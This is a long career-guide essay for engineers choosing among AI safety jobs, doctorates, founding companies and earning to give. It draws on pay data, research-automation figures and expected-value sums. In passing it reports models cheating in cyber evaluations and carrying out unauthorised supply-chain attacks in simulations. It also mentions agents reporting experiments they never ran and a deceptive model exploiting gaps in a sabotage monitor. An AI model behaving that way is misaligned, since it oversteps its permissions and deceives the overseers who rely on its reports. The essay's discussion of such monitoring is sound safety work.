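Clay's LinkedIn figures suggest that about 18 former fellows worked in AI safety for every one at a frontier AI company outside the safety teams. The fellowships would therefore do harm overall only if that one person did more harm than the 18 did good. But the 18 include people in safety jobs at frontier companies, and critics doubt that those jobs help.

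An engineer can make the same mistake as the participant without noticing. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles instead. Someone who has spent a year preparing and has just been offered a very large salary will find it easy to believe that the other role is nearly as good.

### Nonprofits and government institutes

Independent organisations usually have less access than company staff, but the gap has narrowed. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview its employees, and it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. But most of this access depends on the companies' goodwill, and evaluators who need to be invited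 back may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings.

Nonprofits and government institutes don't make money from selling frontier models, so their staff have less reason to play down a bad result. But they aren't completely independent, because many nonprofits rely on funding from Coefficient Giving, and a new government can change an institute's priorities. Moving from a company to one of these organisations can be awkward, because employers that value independence may worry about hiring someone to judge a company in which they still own shares.

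There seems to be no good data comparing job security. Nonprofit jobs often depend on grants that last a year or two. Government institutes can change quickly too, as CAISI has this year. Frontier companies have far more money, but OpenAI's superalignment team lasted less than a year. Job security should matter little to an engineer who could easily find another job, but it has to matter to someone whose visa depends on their employer.

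For most engineers with offers both inside and outside a frontier AI company, I expect the choice to depend on the project. The company is probably the better place for research that needs access to a model during training, but outsiders are better placed to test whether the company's claims are true.

### Questions to ask before accepting an offer

The most useful answers describe something that happened. Talking to someone who has left the team also helps, because those who stay mostly believe in the company.

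- **What would I work on in the first six months, and who could change that?** A job that begins in safety can turn into product work after one reorganisation. The manager should be able to say how often this has happened.
- **When did this team's work last change a release or a training run?** A good answer includes what the team found, who disagreed and what the change cost. If nobody can think of an example, the team may have little influence, or it may be new.
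- **Who decides if the safety team and the product team disagree?** It matters whether the safety team can take a disagreement to the board or an outside evaluator, and whether anyone has done so.
- **How much computing power does the team have this quarter?** OpenAI's superalignment team had a public promise, so it's better to ask what the team has actually used.
- **Can I publish a result that makes the company look bad?** An engineer should ask to see a published example, and find out what they could discuss with a future employer.
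- **What would I have to sign when I leave, and what would happen to my shares?** A lawyer should read the contract before the engineer accepts, particularly any terms on confidentiality or criticism of the company.
- **Would this work happen anyway because customers want it?** If so, the engineer's contribution to safety is probably smaller than the job title suggests.

The engineer should also decide what would make them quit, write it down and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI. Keeping six months' living costs in cash, rather than company shares, would make it easier to quit if that happens.

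## Will AI systems take over the work engineers would do?

AI systems already write most of the code at leading AI companies, and within a few years they will probably run many of the experiments that junior research engineers run now. People still choose the problems, decide what counts as success and judge whether to believe the results. An engineer who could soon do useful work is therefore usually better off starting that work than spending four years on a doctorate, unless the automation doesn't happen until well into the 2030s.

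### How much AI does now

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the share of code AI writes is also a weak measure, because nobody knows how to convert it into time saved.

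OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied a lot with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

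These rates look low compared with METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, or a day and a half of work. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, where that set of tasks stops giving reliable results.

The two measures differ partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people in its measurements to new hires who have never seen the project. A regular member of the team might do the same task much faster because they already know where everything is. Real tasks also depend on old conversations and unwritten preferences that an agent may never see.

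In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He seems right that agents handle much shorter tasks in practice. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so the low starting point isn't much reassurance for engineers.

Agents also use money that could go toward hiring junior staff. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. Over 230 working days, that would be about $550,000, more than the highest salary Anthropic advertises for its alignment engineers. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, but a nonprofit doesn't, and may have to choose between a new hire and a bigger computing budget.

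### How much faster do engineers work?

The most careful measurements come from METR's trials with experienced open-source developers. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, AI made the work slower. The second trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, but METR (2026) considers its results unreliable.

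In a later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each spent eight hours making the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave each person one of two Claude models, so the pilot measures the benefit of using a better model rather than the benefit of using AI over working without it.

The table compares these trials with what Anthropic's staff reported about themselves. The last row comes from METR's 11-week review of the company, as described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

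| Evidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February–June 2025 | AI allowed or not | Tasks took 19% longer (range 2% to 39% longer) |
| Second trial, returning developers | AI allowed or not | 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) |
| Second trial, new developers | AI allowed or not | 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more) |
| Pilot, November 2026 | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 users matched the others' eight-hour result in 4.4 hours |
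| Poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Own estimate, with AI or without | Median of 4 times the output |
| Anthropic staff with its best internal model, autumn 2026 | Own estimate, with AI or without | About 12 times as productive on average |

The second trial probably understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which would have shown the largest gains.

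The self-reports, on the other hand, probably overstate the gain. METR has found developers' estimates of their own speed quite unreliable, and Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. People may also remember the tasks an agent finished quickly more easily than the time they spent finding its mistakes.

Faster coding also speeds up only part of the job. Suppose an engineer spends half the week coding and AI makes that half ten times as fast. The same work would take 55% of a week, so the engineer would be about 1.8 times as fast overall. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that the effective output of Anthropic's researchers has more than doubled, based on the company's eightfold increase in code. The estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

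Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that figure, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Still, a doubling fits better with Kwa's estimate than with a typical employee being 12 times as productive, and the slowdown METR measured in early 2025 is clearly out of date.

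### Why employers expect fewer junior jobs

The employers and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and were starting to use agents to build entire features.

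Senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than junior engineers do. An experienced engineer sees when the agent's code is badly designed and tells it how to fix the problem. A junior engineer often accepts the code because it runs, and the team has to rewrite it later. For example, an agent might add a new type of test to an evaluation by copying 400 lines from an old one. Both tests run, but when someone fixes a scoring error in the old test, the new one still produces wrong scores.

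The largest relevant dataset, from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), supports this only in part. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude judged how well each user seemed to understand the task and whether there was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

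Most of the benefit of expertise came from reaching intermediate level, which suggests that a junior engineer doesn't need 15 years' experience to use agents well. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. People outside software did nearly as well as software engineers.

But passing tests is a poor measure of the problem employers described, since the copied evaluation code would have passed too. The study also doesn't track what happened to the code afterwards. It shows that novices complete fewer tasks, but not how much bad code they accept when they do complete one.

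Senior engineers' advantage may also shrink. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude now reviews every proposed change, and Anthropic found that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot. An engineer who relies mainly on spotting untidy code may therefore have only a few years before software does it equally well.

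None of these studies measures how many beginners employers hire, so they can't show whether the decline in junior jobs has begun. At OpenAI, though, the time researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through both new hires and transfers. Much of the growth came after the Hugging Face attack.

### What AI can do in safety research

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents carried out a safety project almost entirely by themselves. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. The agents were studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

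Anthropic scored the work by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the strong model's 80%, the researchers would have reached about 65% and the agents about 79%.

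However, people had chosen the question and designed the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents may have found techniques that suited the test better than the real problem, and someone still had to try the method elsewhere to find out.

Agents do much worse when nobody has defined success for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, included more open-ended work in METR's tests. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is more encouraging for engineers who want to design evaluations than for those who only want to run them.

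The example of a monitor that checks code for sabotage shows how the job might change. An agent can probably write the 300 sabotaged changes, run the monitor on them and tabulate the ones it missed. The engineer has to decide whether those changes resemble anything a deceptive model would do. If all 300 contain an obvious backdoor, a monitor could catch them all and still miss a subtle change to a random number generator.

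Another reason to keep people involved in safety research is that the agent doing the work may have the same faults as the models it is studying. AISI has found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. A team that lets an agent write a test, run it and interpret the result needs an independent way to check all three.

Research judgement may not stay a human strength for long, though. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so this doesn't show that models have better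 judgement overall. But it does suggest that they are improving at the skill employers expect to need most, which is also the skill Anthropic's residency for senior engineers is meant to bring in.

### Three months or four years?

Mathematics shows how much a field can change during one doctorate. In 2023, leading models struggled with arithmetic. By October 2026, OpenAI had released AI-generated solutions to more than 700 open problems. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 people that autumn, about 85% of them graduate students. Almost 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI's October release.

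The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Some who expect to leave will also stay. Many of the mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* in July were optimistic about their own work. But Jacob Tsimerman, one of that year's Fields medallists, had just joined OpenAI's safety team and was trying to steer others into AI safety. Engineers may soon face more competition from mathematicians for theoretical research jobs.

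To see how timing affects the choice, suppose two engineers start preparing in January 2027. One begins useful safety work after three months, and the other finishes a doctorate after four years. Each year of the first engineer's work counts as one unit. Each year of the second engineer's work counts as a quarter of a unit during the doctorate and two units afterward. Once AI takes over the research, neither engineer adds anything more.

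The fast assumption is March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. This assumption is more pessimistic for engineers than OpenAI's own goal, which is a system that works under human supervision. The middle date comes from a simple model by Kwa, published by METR in February 2026, which predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. The slow date, 2045, is only an illustration.

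| AI takes over the research | Starts after three months | Four-year doctorate | Yearly output the doctorate must lead to, to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2028 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Impossible |
| End of 2032 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 2.4 units |
| End of 2045 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 1.2 units |

Under the fast assumption, the doctorate is the worse choice however good it is, because the engineer never finishes it. Under the slow one, it is the better choice even if it makes the engineer only 20% more productive. If it doubles the engineer's output, it is the better choice only if people are still doing the research after about September 2033. The decision therefore depends on whether automation will take more than seven years, or longer still for a six-year doctorate.

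The calculation counts a year of work in 2027 the same as one in 2040. Work done before AI systems take over their own development may matter more, which favours starting early. The calculation also assumes that the first engineer's work stays useful until the takeover. If that engineer only runs routine experiments, and agents can do this by the end of 2029, the engineer contributes 2.8 units, compared with 5.0 for the doctorate on the middle date. Starting early is then better only if the engineer also learns to choose and check experiments.

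Three months is realistic mainly for someone who already nearly meets a job's requirements. An engineer who needs a year to find useful work would contribute a quarter of a unit by March 2028, slightly less than the doctoral student. Under the fast assumption, applying for jobs now is much more valuable than taking another long course.

Forecasters have mostly moved towards the earlier dates since METR's review of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 is not far below 50%. He also warns against plans that fail if automation takes longer. An engineer who starts work in 2027 can apply for a doctorate in 2029 if progress has slowed, and will probably have a better idea of which question to spend four years on.

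## How does AI safety work compare with founding a company in another field?

Founding a company to solve a hard technical problem gives an engineer more control than a safety job, and a small chance of benefiting a great many people. A safety job usually pays better and carries less financial risk. Which does more good depends mainly on how much one more engineer lowers the risk from AI, and nobody has measured that.

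### Two kinds of company

A consumer start-up usually takes technology that already works and looks for people who want it. Suppose two engineers want to build an app for splitting restaurant bills. They could have a version running in a weekend, especially now that AI writes so much code, and then find out whether anyone will use it. If they give up, their users will switch to a similar app and lose very little.

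When a company takes on a hard technical problem, the main doubt is usually whether it can make the product, rather than whether anyone would buy it. Electricity companies would buy a battery that stored power for four days at a tenth of today's cost, but someone has to work out how to make it. The same goes for a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease or a much cheaper way to reach orbit. A company that succeeds may give people something years before they would otherwise have had it.

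Many companies fall between the two. Software that spots strokes on brain scans is a kind of app and could save lives, while a flying car is very hard to build and might not help many people. An engineer who is tired of consumer apps should ask what would change for other people if the product worked, and how soon someone else would have made it.

### The case for founding

Founders choose their own problem, while fellows and research engineers mostly work on questions that a mentor, manager or funder has picked. For example, a founder who thinks the battery industry has chosen the wrong chemistry only has to convince a few investors to back a different one.

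That control shrinks as the company raises money. The typical founding team owns 55.8% of the company after its first major funding round and 16.1% after its fourth (Series C), according to Carta's *Dynamic duos*. Carta has good data on this because it sells software that tracks company ownership. Founders in energy or space can expect to give up more than founders of software companies. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* puts the typical team's stake after the second round (Series A) at 30.5% in physical industries and 37.5% in digital ones. Founders can sometimes keep control with a smaller stake. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

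Companies can also raise money for experiments that would be too expensive for most grants. Firms that started with venture capital now make up 41% of the value of the US stock market and do 62% of public companies' research and development, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Who Gets Ahead in Venture Capital*. Investors pick companies that already look promising, so some of these firms would have grown anyway, but start-ups are still an important part of technology.

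A company's customers test whether its product works, a kind of test that much safety research lacks. An electricity company that buys 20 batteries will know within a year or two whether they hold their charge. Someone who finds a way to detect deception in today's models may wait much longer to learn whether it works on far more capable ones. But customers are poor judges of things they can't observe, which is one reason drug companies have to run trials.

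Most of the benefit from a successful invention goes to people other than the inventor. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the rest. On that estimate, an invention that earns its company $22 million in extra profit creates about $1 billion in value. Founders with a 16.1% stake would get roughly $3.5 million of that profit.

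Nordhaus inferred the 2.2% from profits and productivity across the economy, so it is a poor guide to any particular start-up. The figure also includes benefits that would have come without the founder. If a rival would have launched the same product six months later, the founder has added only six months of benefit.

### What founders can expect

About four in five new US businesses survive their first year and about half reach their fifth, according to official figures cited in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Survey finds failure doesn't scare founders*. Those figures include restaurants and hairdressers, and a business can survive for five years without making its owner much money.

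The best-known study of founders' rewards, *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010), covers companies backed by venture capital. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025, updated July 2026) repeats the analysis with much more data. An "exit" here is a sale, stock market listing or closure.

| | Hall and Woodward | Azevedo and colleagues |
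|---|---|---|
| Companies | 22,004 | 157,669 |
| Period | 1987–2008 | 1987–2025 |
| Founders who got nothing at exit | Almost three quarters | 88% |
| Average exit money per founder | $5.8 million (about $9.2 million in 2025 dollars) | $5.6 million after tax, in 2025 dollars |

Azevedo and colleagues think their results are lower mainly because newer databases include more of the companies that failed. The average is also misleading. Of 100 founders, 88 would get nothing, six would get less than about $5 million, and one would get 79% of all the money.

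A founder can get nothing even if someone buys the company. Investors usually have the right to take back their money first, so if they put in $50 million and the company sells for $40 million, the founders may receive none of it. Many founders also leave before the company is sold or goes public. In the 1,300 stock market listings for which Azevedo and colleagues had ownership records, 39% of founders no longer appeared among the shareholders.

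The data can make founding a company look either worse or better than it is. Azevedo and colleagues count missing founders as having received nothing, although some, such as Facebook's early co-founders, became very rich. They also treat a company as closed if it has raised no money for five years, which could include profitable companies that didn't need any. On the other hand, successful companies are more likely to appear in the databases. Nearly half of the companies are still running, and the headline figures combine apps with drug and rocket companies, so 88% is not a reliable failure rate for companies working on hard technical problems.

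About 6.2% of companies exit each year. At the average of $5.6 million, a year of founding is therefore worth about $350,000 in eventual exit money. Azevedo and colleagues calculated how large a pay cut would be worth taking for that chance. Someone who didn't mind risk would give up the full $350,000. A moderately cautious person with a salary of $115,000 after tax should give up no more than about $28,000, because they will very likely never receive any exit money. A more cautious person should give up only about $10,000.

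Most engineers would have to take a bigger pay cut than that. The average founder's salary fell from $132,000 to $75,000 in a year, according to a survey by the accounting firm Pilot (2025). Founders of AI companies in the same survey paid themselves $90,000 (Dataconomy, 2025). Founders' pay tends to rise once they have something to sell, so a founder in medicine or fusion may live on low pay for much longer than an app founder. Money is therefore a bad reason for a cautious person to start a company.

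Founding a company is less urgent than many young engineers suppose. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used administrative records on American firms, workers and owners to show that the founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies were 45 on average when they started. The results were similar in high-technology industries, and founders with experience in the same industry were much more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that waiting helps a particular person, since people who found companies at 45 may have more savings or better ideas than those who don't. But a 28-year-old could clearly still found a company after five years in AI safety.

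A failed company also hurts a founder's career less than their finances. *Failing Just Fine* (2023), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that founders with venture capital went on to jobs about three years more senior than those of people with similar degrees and earlier jobs. Even founders whose companies failed did better than their peers. The founders had already been advancing unusually fast, so some of their advantage probably came from ability that the comparison didn't account for.

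### Problems that nobody pays to solve

A company needs paying customers, and some valuable work doesn't have them. For example, doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, which benefits everyone but severely limits sales. Achaogen, an American drug company, filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, ten months after regulators approved its new antibiotic.

In other cases the benefit is large in total but tiny for each person. Suppose a $10 million research project would prevent $1 billion of harm from AI, spread evenly over eight billion people, so that each person gains 12.5 cents. Nobody will sign a contract for 12.5 cents of protection, and anyone who doesn't pay is protected anyway. The usual solutions are government funding, philanthropy or a law that makes someone pay.

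Several parts of AI safety have customers. A bank will pay for a monitor that stops its coding agent from leaking account details. AI companies pay to protect their models from theft, and would pay outside auditors if a law required audits.

But customers mostly pay to prevent harm to themselves. The bank has no commercial reason to care whether somebody else could use the same model to design a pathogen. Research into how models learn to deceive people has even fewer buyers, because every developer can copy a useful method once a team publishes it. AI companies pay for some of this work, but they are unlikely to pay an outsider to publish results that would delay their next release. Governments could buy methods for checking compliance with an international agreement on AI, but only after they had reached one.

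An engineer who wants to solve a large problem can first ask whether customers would pay for the solution. If so, a company may be the fastest way to deliver it. If not, investors will eventually push the company towards something customers would pay for.

### Scale, neglect and tractability

Effective altruists often compare problems by scale, neglect and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem. Tractability is how much more of the problem gets solved when the resources devoted to it rise by a given percentage. Neglect is how small those resources are now, and so how much one more person adds to them in percentage terms. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of what that person would achieve:

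Good per extra person = good per 1% solved × 1% solved per 1% more people × 1% more people per extra person

An engineer who joins a field of 2,500 people increases its size by 0.04%, while one who joins a field of 250,000 increases it by 0.0004%. If the two fields' problems were equally large and tractable, the first engineer would do 100 times as much good.

AI safety is a very large problem if advanced AI could kill everyone, and a neglected one if only two or three thousand people work on it. Its tractability is much harder to judge. Researchers have built tests and monitors that catch some bad behaviour, but they don't know whether these methods will work on models much more capable than people.

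The worst case in energy storage is less severe than in AI safety, but the benefit of working on it is more certain. Tens of thousands of people work on energy storage, but only a few dozen may be working on the particular chemistry a founder has in mind. Tractability is also easier to measure, because a founder can test whether each prototype stores more energy per dollar than the last.

AI safety also varies by area. Interpretability fellowships attract many good applicants, while companies advertise heavily for security engineers. Comparing a specific battery company with a specific safety job is more useful to an engineer than comparing whole fields, because averages can hide differences within each field that are larger than those between the fields.

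The formula assumes that the best projects in a small field are still available, but a field can be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it.

### Doubts about the case for AI safety

Some people, such as Yann LeCun and the strong forecasters in the 2022 tournament, think the risk is tiny. People who work on AI safety reply that even the forecasters' 0.38% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which would still make the risk one of the world's largest problems.

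That reply works against the forecasters but not against LeCun, who would put the figure far lower. Some people also distrust the method, because multiplying a small guess by eight billion can make almost any speculative danger look important. Engineers who share that distrust can still justify safety work by pointing to harms that have already happened, such as AI agents breaking into other people's systems. But those harms alone are not obviously worse than cancer or air pollution.

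The claim that AI safety is neglected has held up less well, now that funding is growing fast and fellows outnumber research posts. Sceptics of the claim seem to be right about junior research jobs, but they have a weaker case for research management or security. Defenders point out that much more money goes into building AI. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. That comparison doesn't show what one more junior researcher would add.

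Others accept that the risk is large but doubt that an extra researcher can reduce it. They argue that senior people are too busy to supervise more juniors, that AI may soon run the experiments, and that companies can ignore the results. The best reply is that the value of safety work probably varies enormously. An engineer whose test stops one dangerous release could matter more than a hundred whose papers nobody uses. This is encouraging only for engineers with some reason to think they would be unusually good at safety work, and founders have to make the same judgment about starting a company.

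### Pay and security

The table combines advertised salaries from 2026 with survey and company figures for 2025.

| Employer and job | Pay | Main financial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment engineer | $350,000–$500,000 a year, plus shares | The shares fall before staff can sell them |
| OpenAI, average for all staff in 2025 | $1.5 million in shares, plus salary | Same |
| METR, application security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 a year | Grants end |
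| UK AISI, most technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 a year, plus pension | Government priorities change |
| Horizon fellow in US government | $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 for benefits | The placement ends within two years |
| Start-up founder, 2025 average | $75,000 a year ($90,000 in AI), plus shares | The company fails |

METR probably pays near the top of the range for nonprofits. The OpenAI figure, from *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), covers about 4,000 employees, most of whom don't work on safety. A few very large awards could pull the average well above what an ordinary engineer receives.

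Anthropic's shares are harder to value. Its stock-based pay cost $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That is at least $415,000 for each of the 5,300 people it employed by September. But this is an accounting cost, and much of it may relate to people who joined when the company was worth far less. Most newer share awards take four years to earn in full. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* says eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the annual results.

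Safety staff who own shares in their employer also have a financial reason to want it to keep developing AI. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI plans for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. An engineer should have an honest answer to that question before joining, and be able to live on the salary alone.

Over five years, an alignment engineer on $400,000 would earn $2 million before tax, not counting shares. A founder on $75,000 would earn $375,000 in salary, plus an average of $1.75 million from an exit. The totals are close, but 88% of founders would receive nothing from an exit.

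### Earning to give

An engineer can also stay in a well-paid job and donate part of the salary, which effective altruists call earning to give. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists earning to give and founding organisations among its "other top paths", separately from the paths focused on AI.

Donations probably achieve more outside AI safety than within it now. A donation of $100,000 a year is about one ten-thousandth of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026, and Coefficient has a greater shortage of people than of projects. Small donors can still help groups that want to depend less on one funder, or fund inexpensive work before a large foundation has had time to assess it.

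Donating to global health charities is a better benchmark. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones save a life for very roughly $5,000. At that price, donating $100,000 a year for five years would save about 100 lives. An engineer would need a high salary and the discipline to keep giving, but no special talent for research or business.

Founders could donate more on average. The tenth million dollars would do a charity nearly as much good as the first, so a founder who planned to give the money away would have less reason to avoid risk. A founder who gave away half of any exit money would donate an average of $875,000 for five years' work, enough to save about 175 lives, though the most likely donation is nothing. People also change their minds about giving when they become rich. Mint reports that even the pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their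 shares are non-binding.

### An expected-value comparison

Suppose an engineer has five years and is choosing between founding a company to develop a new medical treatment and working in AI safety. The expected value of each option is the sum of each outcome's benefit multiplied by its probability. The inputs here are invented, and benefit is measured in lives saved.

| | Medical company | AI safety |
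|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% chance that the treatment works and reaches patients | 50% chance of a suitable job after a year's preparation |
| Benefit if successful | 10,000 lives saved before a rival would have offered the same treatment | Four years' work, each cutting the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million |
| The engineer's share of the credit | 10%, with the rest going to colleagues and investors | All of it, since the figure is for one person |
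| Expected lives saved | 10% × 10,000 × 10% = 100 | 50% × 4 × 80 = 160 |

The 80 comes from dividing eight billion people by 100 million. Safety work comes out ahead here, and founding the company is about as good as donating $100,000 a year.

Small changes in the estimates can reverse the result. The company has the higher total if its chance of success is above 16%, or if the chance of getting a safety job is below about 31%. Donating half the exit money would also put the company ahead by raising its total to about 275, though a well-paid safety engineer could donate too. An engineer can check these estimates, for example by showing the design to three people who have developed similar treatments, or by applying for a few safety jobs.

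The reduction in extinction risk is much harder to estimate, and plausible guesses differ by a factor of 100 or more. Founding the company does more good if a year of safety work cuts the risk by less than one in 160 million. Suppose the field's 2,500 people together reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point each year. The average person then reduces it by one in 2.5 million, and the safety job is worth 6,400 lives. But if an extra engineer adds only 1% as much as the average, because others would have done the most important work anyway, the job is worth 64 lives and the company does more good. If the work speeds up dangerous AI, the job's value could be negative.

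The answer also depends on two questions that research on start-ups can't settle. One is whether to count people who haven't been born yet, which would favour safety work heavily. The other is whether a one-in-100-million chance of saving everyone is equal to saving 80 people. Deciding that it isn't would favour the company or the donations. An engineer who feels sure of the answer after a calculation like this is probably sure because of the assumptions they started with.

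### Which skills carry over

Someone who has run a technical start-up has usually worked without supervision, hired people and dropped a favourite project when money ran short. AI safety employers find these abilities scarce, particularly among candidates for research manager and head of operations roles. Former founders are also used to explaining technical ideas to people who don't share their background, which is a large part of governance work.

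Some founders' habits, such as showing investors the run in which the product worked, are less helpful in AI safety, where engineers need to look for the runs in which it failed. If a monitor catches 95% of attempts to sabotage code, a start-up might reasonably ship it and improve it later. A safety researcher should first check whether the missed 5% have something in common, because a deceptive model could learn to exploit that gap.

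Engineers who work on AI safety learn security, how to run careful experiments and how AI agents fail. These skills are increasingly useful in any technical company. For example, a biotech start-up that lets agents plan its lab work needs someone who will notice when an agent has reported an experiment it never ran.

AI safety work teaches much less about selling than founding a company does. A researcher with a three-year grant may never have to persuade a customer to pay, set a price or decide whom to lay off. Knowledge of an industry also doesn't transfer well to other fields, and Azoulay and colleagues found that it matters a great deal for founders. Five years of testing AI agents would be excellent preparation for founding a cybersecurity company, but a future battery founder would learn more from two years at a battery company.

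## When does it make sense to found an AI safety organisation?

An engineer can combine the two careers by founding an organisation that works on AI safety. This makes sense for someone who has found an important problem that nobody is working on and knows the field well enough to tell good work on it from bad. The founder also needs a funder or customer who wants the problem solved. Most engineers don't meet these conditions yet, and would do better to join a small team or work for someone else first.

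### Who pays, and what they want

A nonprofit can work on problems that no customer would pay to solve. It depends mostly on short grants, so its leaders have to keep persuading funders that the research is useful. Many new groups start under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds their money and handles the paperwork.

An ordinary company raises money by selling shares to investors, who want sales to grow quickly and eventually want to sell their shares at a profit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can raise money in the same way, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. The purpose therefore gives little protection if the investors and directors both lose interest in it.

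Customers also put pressure on a safety company. A bank that buys an AI monitor will complain about false alarms long before it asks whether the monitor would catch a deceptive model. An AI company that pays for an evaluation can choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, started as a nonprofit and became a public benefit corporation. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was a MATS fellow in winter 2022–23, according to the programme's *Marius Hobbhahn*, and has said that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS.

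Apollo launched in London in May 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, many of whom had worked together before. It said at launch that it had enough money to start but needed another $1.4 million for its first year. A month later it received $1,535,480, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). That is about $190,000 for each of the eight, and Apollo acknowledged that it was paying below the market rate. A later grant added $2,178,700.

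UK AISI soon hired Apollo to develop tests for deception, and Apollo also looked for weaknesses in an OpenAI service that lets customers train models further. In the six months to December 2024, its top candidates accepted every job it offered. But it still had no funder willing to commit a million dollars or more every year, and its leaders spent a lot of their time raising money (Apollo Research, 2024).

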